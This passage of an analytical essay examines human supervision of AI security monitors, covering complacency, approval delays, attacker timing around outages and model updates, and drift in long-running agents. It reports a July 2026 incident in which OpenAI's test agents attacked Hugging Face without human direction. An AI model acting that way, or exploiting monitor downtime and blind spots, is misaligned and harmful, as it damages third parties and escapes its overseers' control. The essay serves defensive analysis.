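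A more accurate AI can reduce missed alerts even if it makes its supervisor complacent. Suppose a supervisor rechecks every alert the AI closes and catches 70% of its misses. If the AI misses 5% of real alerts, the two together miss 1.5%. If a better AI misses 1% and the supervisor becomes so complacent that she catches only 10% of its misses, the two together miss 0.9%.

A weak machine can leave a person no better off than working alone, or even worse off. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60% will together miss 8% if their errors are unrelated. But if the AI's presence makes the person relax and catch only 50%, they will together miss 50% × 40%, or 20%, the same share the person would have missed without the AI. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people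 may do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%.

These averages assume that attacks do not depend on the machine's weaknesses. An attacker who has tested a method against the same product can choose one that the AI always misses. The defense then rests entirely on the supervisor, who now catches 10% instead of 70%. Better automation can therefore reduce the number of successful attacks while making the best-planned ones more likely to succeed. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes a related problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and gives them less practice at it.

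People rely on the machine less if they have to reach their own decision before seeing its recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the remedies that have worked, and notes that explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A company cannot require people to decide first on every alert. A small gain in an AI's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability with each, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one and 29.6% from the other.

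### Getting a decision at night

A supervisor who believes the warning may still need someone else's permission to act. In 1973 Golda Meir's meeting on mobilization began more than four hours after news of the coming war woke her, and less than six hours before the attack.

In the earlier ransomware example, a company with AI triage needed 19 minutes to respond at night, 15 of them for a manager's approval. During working hours approval might take two minutes, for a total of six. Attacking at night therefore helps only an intruder who needs between six and 19 minutes. The average intruder CrowdStrike reports takes 29 minutes and would be too slow even at night, while the fastest takes 27 seconds and would succeed even during the day. With a human analyst in place of the AI, attacking at night helps intruders who need between 39 and 52 minutes. AI triage shortens the response both day and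 night, so only faster intruders benefit from the night, but the 13-minute difference remains until someone changes the approval rule.

Group decisions are slower still. Suppose five managers can approve a shutdown, and each has a 60% chance of answering the telephone within ten minutes at 3 a.m. The chance of reaching enough of them in that time is 99% if the rules require one approval, 68% if they require three, and 8% if they require all five. Requiring several approvals protects against a rash decision, which matters most when nobody can reverse it. A company that can reopen its online shop an hour later has little reason to require three.

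Fear of being blamed for a needless closure can delay a decision even when everyone is awake. Suppose closing the shop needlessly costs the company $50,000, and closing it during a real attack saves $950,000. The company should close the shop whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 5%. A manager who expects the same blame for a needless closure as for a missed attack will wait until the chance reaches 50%. If she thinks others will share the blame for a missed attack, she will wait longer.

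A written probability from an AI system could make a manager more or less careful. A manager who ignores a recorded warning of 30% has to explain that decision afterwards, but one who receives no warning can blame the software. Petrov doubted the Soviet satellites' warning partly because the system was new. An officer would have found the warning harder to doubt if the system had been right for ten years, and harder to believe if it had given a false alarm every month.

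### Attackers that don't tire either

FlipIt suggests that a defender who keeps deciding at a human pace while the attacker automates can lose the whole advantage. If AI cuts both sides' costs in the earlier example to a tenth, the defender's benefit stays at 0.75, because it depends only on the ratio of the costs, but the defender has to reset every 2.4 days instead of every 24. If AI cuts only the attacker's cost, from 12 days of control to 1.2, and a person still has to work through each reset at a cost of 3 days, the defender's benefit falls to zero and the attacker's rises from zero to 0.6.

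The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an early example of an attack that AI agents carried out without human direction. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI dates the main attack from July 8, while Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, gives July 9. The rest of the sequence is clearer:

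| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | The attack begins |
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak, from Saturday to Monday |
| 13 to 16 | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | OpenAI's internal monitoring raises an alert about unusual activity |
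| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives some support to both the first and third views. It credits AI triage with finding the intrusion by connecting separate signals. AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which the company says would usually take days. But the intruder had been active for at least four days by then.

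The disclosure does not give the time of the first alert, so it doesn't show whether the software or the people took longer to react. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that people had been harder to reach at weekends. Nothing indicates that the agents waited for a weekend, and a five-day attack that starts on a random day will include part of one six times out of seven.

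An attacker that doesn't tire can fail often and keep trying. Forlini reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions achieved nothing. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks, who compared them to "a burglar that never gets tired" who tries a thousand doors at once. Rob Lee, writing for SANS, a security training company, adds that such an attacker doesn't pause between phases. Defenders can no longer count on those pauses to catch up.

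That activity also leaves traces. Lee reports that the early probes were each too weak to reach the threshold for escalation. Suppose each probe is only 1.5 times as common during an attack as at other times. One probe is very weak evidence of an attack, but 20 unrelated probes multiply the odds of one by more than 3,000. Probes from one source are seldom unrelated, so the real gain is smaller, but software can add up weak signals that no analyst would connect.

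It is hard to judge from one incident how much time AI attackers will leave people to make decisions. In that incident, the intrusion took days. If attackers shorten that to a few minutes, people will have to make their decisions in advance. Lee recommends naming a person responsible for each AI agent and authorizing the agent's shutdown beforehand.

### Updates, outages and long runs

An attacker facing a tireless monitor can look for the hours when it is switched off or has just been changed. Companies often schedule maintenance at night or on a weekend to avoid disturbing staff, which makes those times attractive to attackers again. If a monitor is down for eight hours a year, an attack at a random time has about a one in 1,000 chance of falling within those hours, but an attacker who knows the schedule can choose to attack then.

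The defender also knows the schedule and, unusually, can prepare for a known date. Paying two analysts to stand by for those eight hours costs very little compared with covering every night of the year. Unplanned outages are harder to cover. Criminals exploited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which they had not caused, by sending out malicious files disguised as a repair. Attackers can also cause an outage themselves, as Hamas did when it attacked the cameras on the Gaza border.

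When a vendor releases a retrained detection model, an attacker who has bought the product can test it the same day, while the defender's staff still know only the old version's mistakes. Staff may also trust the new version because of the old one's record. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Running both versions side by side for a few weeks would show where they disagree, but it would also give staff more alerts to review.

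An AI monitor may still get worse between updates, though not for the reasons people do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which tested how language models respond as anomalies become rarer, warns against assuming that these models show a vigilance decrement. Human decline depends on attention and the body, whereas a model that handles each alert separately carries nothing over from the last one.

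An agent that keeps notes as it works carries its earlier conclusions forward, including the wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists several ways in which long runs go wrong, including contamination, where an agent stores a mistake and reuses it, and drift away from the original goal. A monitor might wrongly record on Monday that a server's odd traffic is a backup, then close every alert about that server for the rest of the week. The chance of at least one serious error also grows with the number of steps. At 1% per step, it is about 10% over ten steps and 63% over 100. Restarting the agent clears its mistaken notes, but also the correct ones, such as which old programs the company has decided to keep.

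There is little field evidence about monitors that run for months. A study of 86 deployed AI systems, cited in the same paper, found that 68% of them ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Monitors can miss signals even in short runs. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* reports that models given one task leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise report. A monitor told to look for ransomware might therefore fail to report signs of a spy at any hour, and a supervisor who trusted it would have no reason to look for them.
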